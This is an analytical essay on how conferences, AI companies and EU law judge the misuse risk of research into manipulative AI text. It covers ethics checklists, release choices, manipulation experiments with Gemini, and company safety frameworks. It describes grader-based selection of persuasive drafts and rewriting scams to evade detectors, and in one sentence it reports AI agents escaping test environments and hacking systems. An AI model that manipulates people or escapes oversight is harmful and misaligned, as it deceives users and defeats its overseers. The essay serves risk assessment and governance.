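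Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should point out a harmful application if their work leads directly to it. For example, a paper that improves generative models may reasonably mention deepfakes made for disinformation, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help someone train a deepfake generator faster. This sensibly spares most authors from speculation, but the harmful applications of a grader of manipulative text clearly need discussion.

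*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making a model less likely to write text that a reward model scores badly. The method trains a second model to write such text, then trains the first model to avoid it. In the paper's small demonstration, the bad outputs were mostly swear words. The method looks generic because it works with any reward model, but if the reward model penalised manipulation, the second model would learn to manipulate. Authors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a direct path to harm.

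NeurIPS is firmer about release. Its code of ethics says that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences in language research, has authors complete a checklist when they submit to ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system its conferences share. Authors must say whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. The guidance lists disinformation and fake profiles as examples of risks, and suggests precautions such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences alongside attacks. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and that answer alone is not a reason for rejection. According to the checklist, approval from an ethics board does not remove the need to discuss effects on society.

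Kaffee and colleagues proposed a more specific list of eight questions in *Thorny Roses*. The first is whether authors have stated the intended use of what they release. The next four are whether someone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them deliberately. The last three are whether the authors used any available help to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to think about it, and whether its ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it.

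The answer to the manipulation question is obviously yes for a paper on manipulative text, so the question adds little. The ethics board question is about an approval that US boards have no authority to give under the federal rule. None of the three checklists includes a prompt for authors to name a baseline or estimate how much their work adds to it. Readers would need that information to judge the claim that the added risk is small.

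### How authors fill them in

The ACL began publishing authors' answers to its Responsible NLP Checklist with EMNLP 2025, one of its main conferences. ACL Rolling Review also reminded authors in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that misleading answers can get a paper rejected without review. Jinnath and Zhao's *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) used software to extract and analyse the checklists of all 3,214 papers in the conference's two main tracks.

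Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. This figure seems to combine the answers "no" and "not applicable" to the question about risks. The answer was "no" for only 223 of the 1,809 papers in the more selective track (12%), so it must have been "not applicable" for about 40%. That may be a fair answer for a paper on, say, finding verbs in medieval Latin. Jinnath and Zhao do not report separate results for work on persuasion, so we cannot tell from their study how many authors ignored a serious risk.

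Other findings are harder to excuse. About one in six authors who answered "no" to the risk question gave no explanation, although the rules require one. Some who answered "yes" pointed to a section that discussed only technical limitations. In the more selective track, 15.5% of checklists (6% according to the paper's abstract) contained contradictory answers, for example that the authors had used no data, code or models but had documented them. Overall, 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were missing or had at most ten words. Length is a crude measure of quality, though, since a short explanation such as "We release no data or models" can be a good one.

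Some of this carelessness probably comes from doubts that the exercise is worthwhile. The survey in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* began when the ACL's executive board asked its special interest groups about the negative effects of their work. Emiel van Miltenburg, who then chaired the group on text generation, sent questions to its mailing list of 400 to 500 people in October 2024 and got 23 replies, a response rate of about 5%. The respondent who compared text generation to matches and hammers was one of only two who saw no point in the survey. The other wrote that people could misuse text generation, but that this was true of any technology. With so few replies, we cannot tell how common this view is, and people who hold it may be the least likely to answer such a survey.

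Van Miltenburg replied that society pays academics to produce and share knowledge, so they should think about how it affects society. That is a reason to think about misuse in general, but it doesn't explain why text generation needs more thought than hammers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give a better answer in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They observe that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, but that it would be strange to blame the manufacturers. They therefore suggest reserving the term "dual use" for technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Someone with a text generator can write to a million people, far more than anyone could attack with a hammer.

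Seven respondents to the text-generation survey said some topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, and their examples included writing persuasive text for manipulation. Van Miltenburg thought there could be good reasons to study every topic they listed, if researchers handled it carefully.

### When a reviewer raises a concern

At ACL conferences, any reviewer or editor can flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics chairs dismiss mistaken flags and send each remaining paper to one ethics reviewer. According to Bender (2024), the ethics committee can recommend accepting the paper, rejecting it, or accepting it if the authors make specified changes, which the committee then checks.

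The reviewer's task is to look for substantial ethical problems, which the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* define as "increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. Those norms are a baseline that can drift, just as a baseline of existing models can. A reviewer may see the first dataset of machine-written propaganda that a conference accepts as unusual, but by the tenth, such datasets are normal, even if each one has made propaganda slightly easier to produce.

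The guidance is also inconsistent about misuse. The recommendations list dual use among the problems a reviewer might raise, including a failure to consider how applications of the research could harm people. But they also say ethics chairs should consider only how the authors carried out the research, and the ACL Ethics Committee tells conference organisers that chairs should not review "future uses beyond what authors discuss". If reviewers follow this literally, authors can avoid scrutiny of a possible misuse by not mentioning it.

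A sensitive topic alone does not require an ethics review. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) gives the example of a dataset for detecting misinformation, which might "raise eyebrows" because of its potential dual use but does not automatically need a review. The guidelines were intended to reduce false alarms, because reviewers had flagged a large majority of papers without giving a reason, or had written something like "no ethical concerns" in the space for it.

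An ethics reviewer can still influence what authors release. In one of the committee's example reviews, a system could expose people as gay or transgender, including some who have told nobody, and could wrongly label others who are neither. The reviewer sees no way to prevent the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data or code. A reviewer could recommend the same for a system that generates manipulative text.

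The ACL Ethics Committee says it is "sorely lacking" the people to do all the reviewing it would like. In the past, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review. ACL Rolling Review (2026) reports about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, so at that rate about 680 would receive one. If each reviewer took 2.5 papers, that would require about 270 reviewers.

### Estimating how likely misuse is

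Checklists include the question of whether someone could misuse a system, and for manipulative text the answer is nearly always yes. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), named for plausibility, performance and observed use, offers a way to estimate how likely people are to misuse a particular system for a particular purpose. Researchers first have to name the misuse, perhaps by asking experts or looking at how people abused earlier systems, because the framework cannot assess a misuse nobody has thought of.

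Researchers test plausibility by checking whether the system can do the job even once, usually by red-teaming, which means playing the part of a misuser. For a grader of persuasive text, testers might write twenty versions of a scam message and see whether the grader picks a convincing one. Success shows that the misuse is plausible, but failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because better instructions, further training or extra tools might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore recommend a safety margin, so that misuse counts as plausible even if the system only comes close to succeeding.

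The performance stage measures how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the job compared with the alternatives. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. This drew policymakers' attention but did not test whether the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. In later studies that made this comparison, the danger was less clear. Experiments that compare AI persuasion with canvassers and advertisements also belong to this stage. Goldstein and Sastry anticipated that once models were as persuasive as the best humans, researchers might need to compare new systems with other models instead of with people. AI now beats champion debaters in text conversations, so researchers do need to compare models with each other.

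The final stage is to observe what people do with the system, who they are, and how often they do it. The evidence comes from AI companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases. Without this evidence, experts often guess wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. But this evidence is incomplete, because many misusers are never caught and a new system may attract people who ignored the old one.

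A university group about to publish can complete only the first two stages, because nobody outside the group has used its system yet. It can borrow evidence about observed use from similar systems. The framework also estimates only likelihood, so authors still have to consider how bad the harm would be and how much good the work would do.

### A framework from biology

Biologists have a formal category for hazardous work, "dual use research of concern". It covers research that could reasonably be expected to produce something people could directly use against public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In 2007 a US advisory board listed seven kinds of research that deserve particular attention. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted the list for language models.

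| Research in biology that... | The version for language models |
|---|---|
| makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Makes disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks more effective |
| disrupts immunity | Outpaces defences such as fact-checking and watermarks |
| helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, detect or control |
| helps an agent spread | Disguises malicious text or code, and produces it faster than people can check |
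| changes which hosts an agent can infect | Lowers costs, so that more people can misuse the technology |
| makes a population more susceptible | Increases people's reliance on AI text and erodes trust in other sources |
| creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Creates new kinds of harm, or new uses for known methods of attack |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI as a whole meets these criteria, which makes the list less useful to an editor deciding which papers on language models deserve a closer look. The criteria work better on individual projects. For example, a method for rewriting scams until no detector flags them fits the row on evading detection, but a study of how often chatbots flatter their users fits none of the rows very well.

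The biological framework's history gives some reason for caution. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, they first gave historical curiosity as their motive and added a public-health purpose in a late revision of the paper. Other teams later altered a bird flu virus to spread through the air between mammals, and they also said the work was essential for public health, which critics doubted. The resulting restrictions on publication lasted only a few months, though a freeze on US federal funding continued until 2017. Authors can just as easily add a sentence about helping defenders to a paper on manipulation shortly before submission, so reviewers should ask whether anyone has used the work for defence or plans to.

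Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend standardised tests for deliberate abuse and red-teaming by independent people, with the results published alongside the model. They also want watermarks that identify machine-written text, and clear rules for dividing responsibility among developers, users and others. They acknowledge that the biological guidelines' instruction to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" is hard to apply in a laboratory, and that strict rules could keep newer research teams from publishing. They also note that the biological framework depends on government funding for enforcement, whereas private companies fund most of the leading language models.

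### What to release

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) pointed out in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* that researchers can decide separately what to release, when to release it and who gets access. Developers tried several combinations of these choices in the early years of large language models.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of misuse. It published only the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its text. But two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so the delay did not keep the capability out of circulation. We also can't tell whether the staged release prevented any harm, since a model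 as weak as GPT-2 might have done little harm anyway.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) made the opposite choice with Grover, a model they built to write fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they reported that Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best other detector they tested reached 73%. They therefore argued that releasing the generator would help defenders. The argument was reasonable, but it soon weakened. OpenAI found that a detector built on a different model, RoBERTa, was better at recognising GPT-2's text than a detector of similar size built on GPT-2. Recognising machine-written text also protects people less than it did in 2019, because so much honest text is now machine-written.

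When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let only approved customers send it text, so that it could monitor them and cut them off. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model, analyzed who might misuse it. OpenAI had watched online forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2, and found few experiments and no successful campaigns. In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, this was evidence of observed use. Such evidence dates quickly, and within a few years propagandists from several countries were using ChatGPT.

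For a project on manipulative text today, the choice is different for each thing the authors could release.

| Item | What a misuser gains | What others lose if authors withhold it | A middle course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, and evidence that it works | Results they can check and build on | Leave out the most effective prompts |
| Code | Time saved on engineering | An easy way to repeat the experiment | Publish the code for testing but not for generating text |
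| Data | Material for training a generator or grader | Material for training detectors | Share it with vetted researchers under an agreement |
| Generator's weights | A working tool that nobody can recall | The ability to study how the model works inside | Run it on a server and monitor use |
| Grader's weights | Unlimited scoring of drafts in private | The ability to screen confidential messages on their own computers | Run it on a server and limit the number of requests |

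Request limits suit graders particularly well, because best-of-*k* selection needs many scores per message sent. A moderator needs 10,000 scores to check 10,000 reported messages, while a fraudster who picks each of 10,000 messages from twenty drafts needs 200,000. The authors could make the grader less useful for selection by returning only "manipulative" or "not manipulative" instead of a score from 0 to 100, though a fraudster could still look for drafts that pass. The drawbacks are that someone has to pay for the server, defenders have to send it other people's private messages, and a patient misuser could collect enough answers to train a copy.

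Some recent papers release their materials only in part or to selected people. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning*, for example, shared its data only with vetted researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld their raw conversations for privacy reasons, which also kept the most expensive part of their grader from people who might misuse it. But their best published prompt added about as much persuasive effect as the grader did for Llama. Authors who want to limit misuse therefore need to know which part of their system produces the effect, and it may not be the part that looks most dangerous.

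### Do these procedures change decisions?

Ethics review can change what conferences accept. In 2020, NeurIPS organisers sent 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data. Removing data changes what a misuser can get, but revising a statement may not. These totals do not show how many concerns were about deliberate misuse. The ACL Ethics Committee asks its chairs to record how many papers are flagged by reviewers and rejected on ethical grounds. If the ACL published those figures with the reasons, readers could see how often misuse affects a decision.

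There is less evidence that checklists make a difference. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier analysis of more than 10,000 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were more likely to be accepted. But careful authors probably both write better papers and answer "yes" more often. Jinnath and Zhao's own data cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether the answers influenced reviewers. A conference could test whether a checklist changes what authors release by asking a random subset of them about their baseline and their reasons for releasing each item, then comparing what the two groups release.

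Even a strict conference has limited power over release, because many authors post their papers, and often their code and models, online before reviewers see them. Rejection denies the authors a publication credit but doesn't take their work offline. Funders can act earlier. *Thorny Roses* describes a trial of an Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel examines research proposals for harm to society, including deliberate misuse. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues ran the trial at Stanford with 41 proposals, and researchers could not receive their grants until they had completed the review. Afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said it had influenced the design of their project. They may have overstated the influence of a panel that controlled their funding, and the figure doesn't show that any project became safer. Such a panel also has no power over researchers who don't need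 its grants, including those at the companies that build the most persuasive models.

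## How do AI companies and governments judge the same capability?

The companies that build the most persuasive models largely decide for themselves which dangerous abilities to test for before release, although European law now limits that freedom. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangers that can hold up a release, and five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list.

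### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion is also absent from the "research categories", which OpenAI does not yet track but wants to study further.

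OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the capability could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the same people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with earlier tools, such as those of 2021.
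- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and points to its definition of severe harm, but it does not address each criterion. Persuasion seems to meet at least two of them. Researchers can measure it, as the contest with debaters showed, and in 2021 nobody could hold thousands of simultaneous conversations at that level for about a dollar each. OpenAI's case is stronger on severity. Persuasive text could conceivably kill thousands of people, for example by turning a population against vaccination during an epidemic, but nobody has measured an effect like that. Whether persuasion meets the last criterion is debatable. Most shifts in opinion fade within months, but an election result stands even if voters later change their minds back.

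Instead of tracking the capability, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures. The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, under which OpenAI prohibited using its products to manipulate political views. The others are restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and the investigations behind its threat reports. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and has supported technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Such labels suit images and video better than text, because anyone can copy text without the label.

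Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the removal the one big change its author is "definitely not okay with", because tracking persuasion had been a strength of the first version that other companies' frameworks lacked. The critique also objects to defending only against "moves I can lay out in detail". That objection is mainly about AI systems that copy themselves, but it applies to persuasion too, because a company that requires a specific route to mass death before it tests an ability will tend to overlook harms spread thinly over many people.

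Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the framework, if a model was below the thresholds, its fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is a particular weakness for persuasion, because OpenAI's own post-training made GPT-4o 3.5 percentage points more persuasive within months.

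In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. An equally large jump in persuasiveness would trigger nothing in OpenAI's framework, because the framework does not track persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version then, although eWeek had reported in August that it was preparing another (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec, which it relies on to address persuasion, around five values that include honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026).

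### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its threshold for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". It is now in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) confirmed that this was still the newest version in late September.

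A model reaches the threshold if it can change beliefs and behaviour in this way while interacting with people, and if this would reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The framework does not define severe scale in numbers, or specify how many people would have to change their minds and by how much. Google would therefore have to judge whether a model that moves opinions by 15 points in an experiment reaches the threshold.

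If a model reaches the threshold, Google may release it publicly only after internal reviewers find that safeguards, such as monitoring and action against abusive accounts, have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A written argument must support that finding. Google also recommends protecting the model's parameters against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

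Under Google's framework, a model below all the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold for weapons, to catch models that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It did not add one for manipulation, so a model that helped fraudsters considerably, but not on a severe scale, would pass. Google says its other safety practices deal with lesser harms.

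Google has listed manipulation as a risk domain in its safety reports since the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate assessment of manipulation that includes tests by independent testers. xAI also tests for harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

### How Google tests for manipulation

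In experiments that gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, Akbulut and colleagues measured *efficacy*, how far the model changes what people believe or do, separately from *propensity*, how often it uses manipulative cues. A model can score high on either measure and low on the other.

The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with one experiment on each subject in the UK (3,590 participants in total), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side of a question. The others talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and in half of these conversations it had instructions to use manipulative cues.

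Participants then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of a roughly $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In health they chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but more likely to cause side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

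| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Gemini with manipulative cues compared with Gemini without them |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or switched their views, and more were willing to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or switched their views, and more staked their bonus | More people strengthened their views |
| Health | With cues, more people switched their views; without cues, fewer strengthened them | More people switched their views |

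Manipulative cues therefore made no measurable difference in politics but some in finance and health. A grader that picks the most manipulative-looking draft might be more useful to someone selling bad investments than to a political propagandist. The experiments do not establish this, because Akbulut and colleagues counted the cues only in the policy conversations.

Efficacy also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only on British and American participants may misjudge the risk elsewhere.

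Efficacy matters more than propensity for misuse, because someone who wants a model to manipulate people can tell it to. Propensity matters more for ordinary users, who have given no such instruction. Simulated users are a poor way to measure propensity, because the model used manipulative cues more often with them than with real people.

These results cannot show whether a model is near Google's threshold without a lot of further judgement. The threshold concerns severe harm, which ethics committees would not let researchers cause, so the experiments measure decisions about a few dollars. The cards are also a fairly weak baseline. They show how people respond to one-sided information without AI, but not how they would respond to a skilled human persuader.

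### What European law says

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires the developers of the largest models to manage the risk of manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, as well as systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Manipulative techniques are banned only if they also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

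This is narrower than Akbulut and colleagues' definition, which does not require a harmful outcome. It would also exclude much of the most persuasive text in the experiments. If a chatbot persuades a voter with thirty claims, most of them accurate, a regulator would struggle to prove either an impaired decision or significant harm.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code identifies four such risks by default: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes both persuasion and deception that distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It could therefore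 cover the well-informed chatbot that Article 5 would probably miss.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that those that follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply with the Act, which is a strong incentive. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

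Because of the code, OpenAI's official risk management covers manipulation again. OpenAI says in *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* that it contributed to the code and endorsed it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how it follows the code, covers assessing and mitigating harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore addresses manipulation in a policy designed to meet legal requirements, while another of its policies leaves out persuasion.

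The duty to manage systemic risks applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By the usual estimate (six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training data), training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of that threshold. Yet with a grader choosing its replies, it was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The code would not require a university that published such a combination to assess its risks.

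Most academic work on manipulation is also exempt from the Act as a whole. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train a manipulative generator to study defences against it. The limits of the exemption are already disputed in another field. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the exemption covered such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

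The exemption does not protect someone who later misuses the laboratory's model. A fraudster who downloads it is not doing research, and Article 5 bans using manipulative systems as well as selling them. But fraud was already a crime, and another ban does little to stop fraudsters the police cannot find.

### Why the answers differ

The institutions disagree partly because they use very different thresholds for harm. Suppose an AI system enables fraud that costs a million people $5,000 each. The total of $5 billion is far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, losses to a much smaller group could count as significant harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so $5 billion spread over many separate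 scams might not count. OpenAI can therefore consistently say that persuasion is not a severe risk by its own definition while a regulator treats it as a serious one.

OpenAI and Google differ less over the baseline. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline for its "net new" criterion, and Google measures the additional harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Neither company can therefore cite today's chatbots as evidence that a model falls below its threshold, though authors often cite them to argue that their own work adds little risk. The companies consider competitors' models later, when they decide which safeguards to require.

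The companies also draw different conclusions from how slowly manipulation causes harm. A capability whose harm develops gradually, and which society can counter, would fail OpenAI's last criterion, so OpenAI would take it off the list. Google makes much the same observation about speed and social defences, but uses it only to decide how much to spend on security. It still tests for manipulation, so it has a better chance of noticing if the risk grows.

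OpenAI's decision also relies on being able to monitor how people use its models. If it has underestimated the risk of persuasion, its investigators may see propagandists or fraudsters using ChatGPT, and the company can close their accounts and change the model. This is a reasonable way to handle a harm that builds up slowly, provided OpenAI keeps looking for it and the model stays on its own servers.

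Closing accounts cannot stop people from misusing a model they have already downloaded. Google's framework warns that releasing a model's parameters may let people remove its safeguards. OpenAI's framework treats such a release as a change that can require new tests, including attempts to fine-tune the model for harm, but only in the categories it tracks. A research group that publishes a grader's parameters or a generator's code therefore cannot use OpenAI's decision as evidence that its own release is safe, and it has to weigh the benefits and harms before publication.
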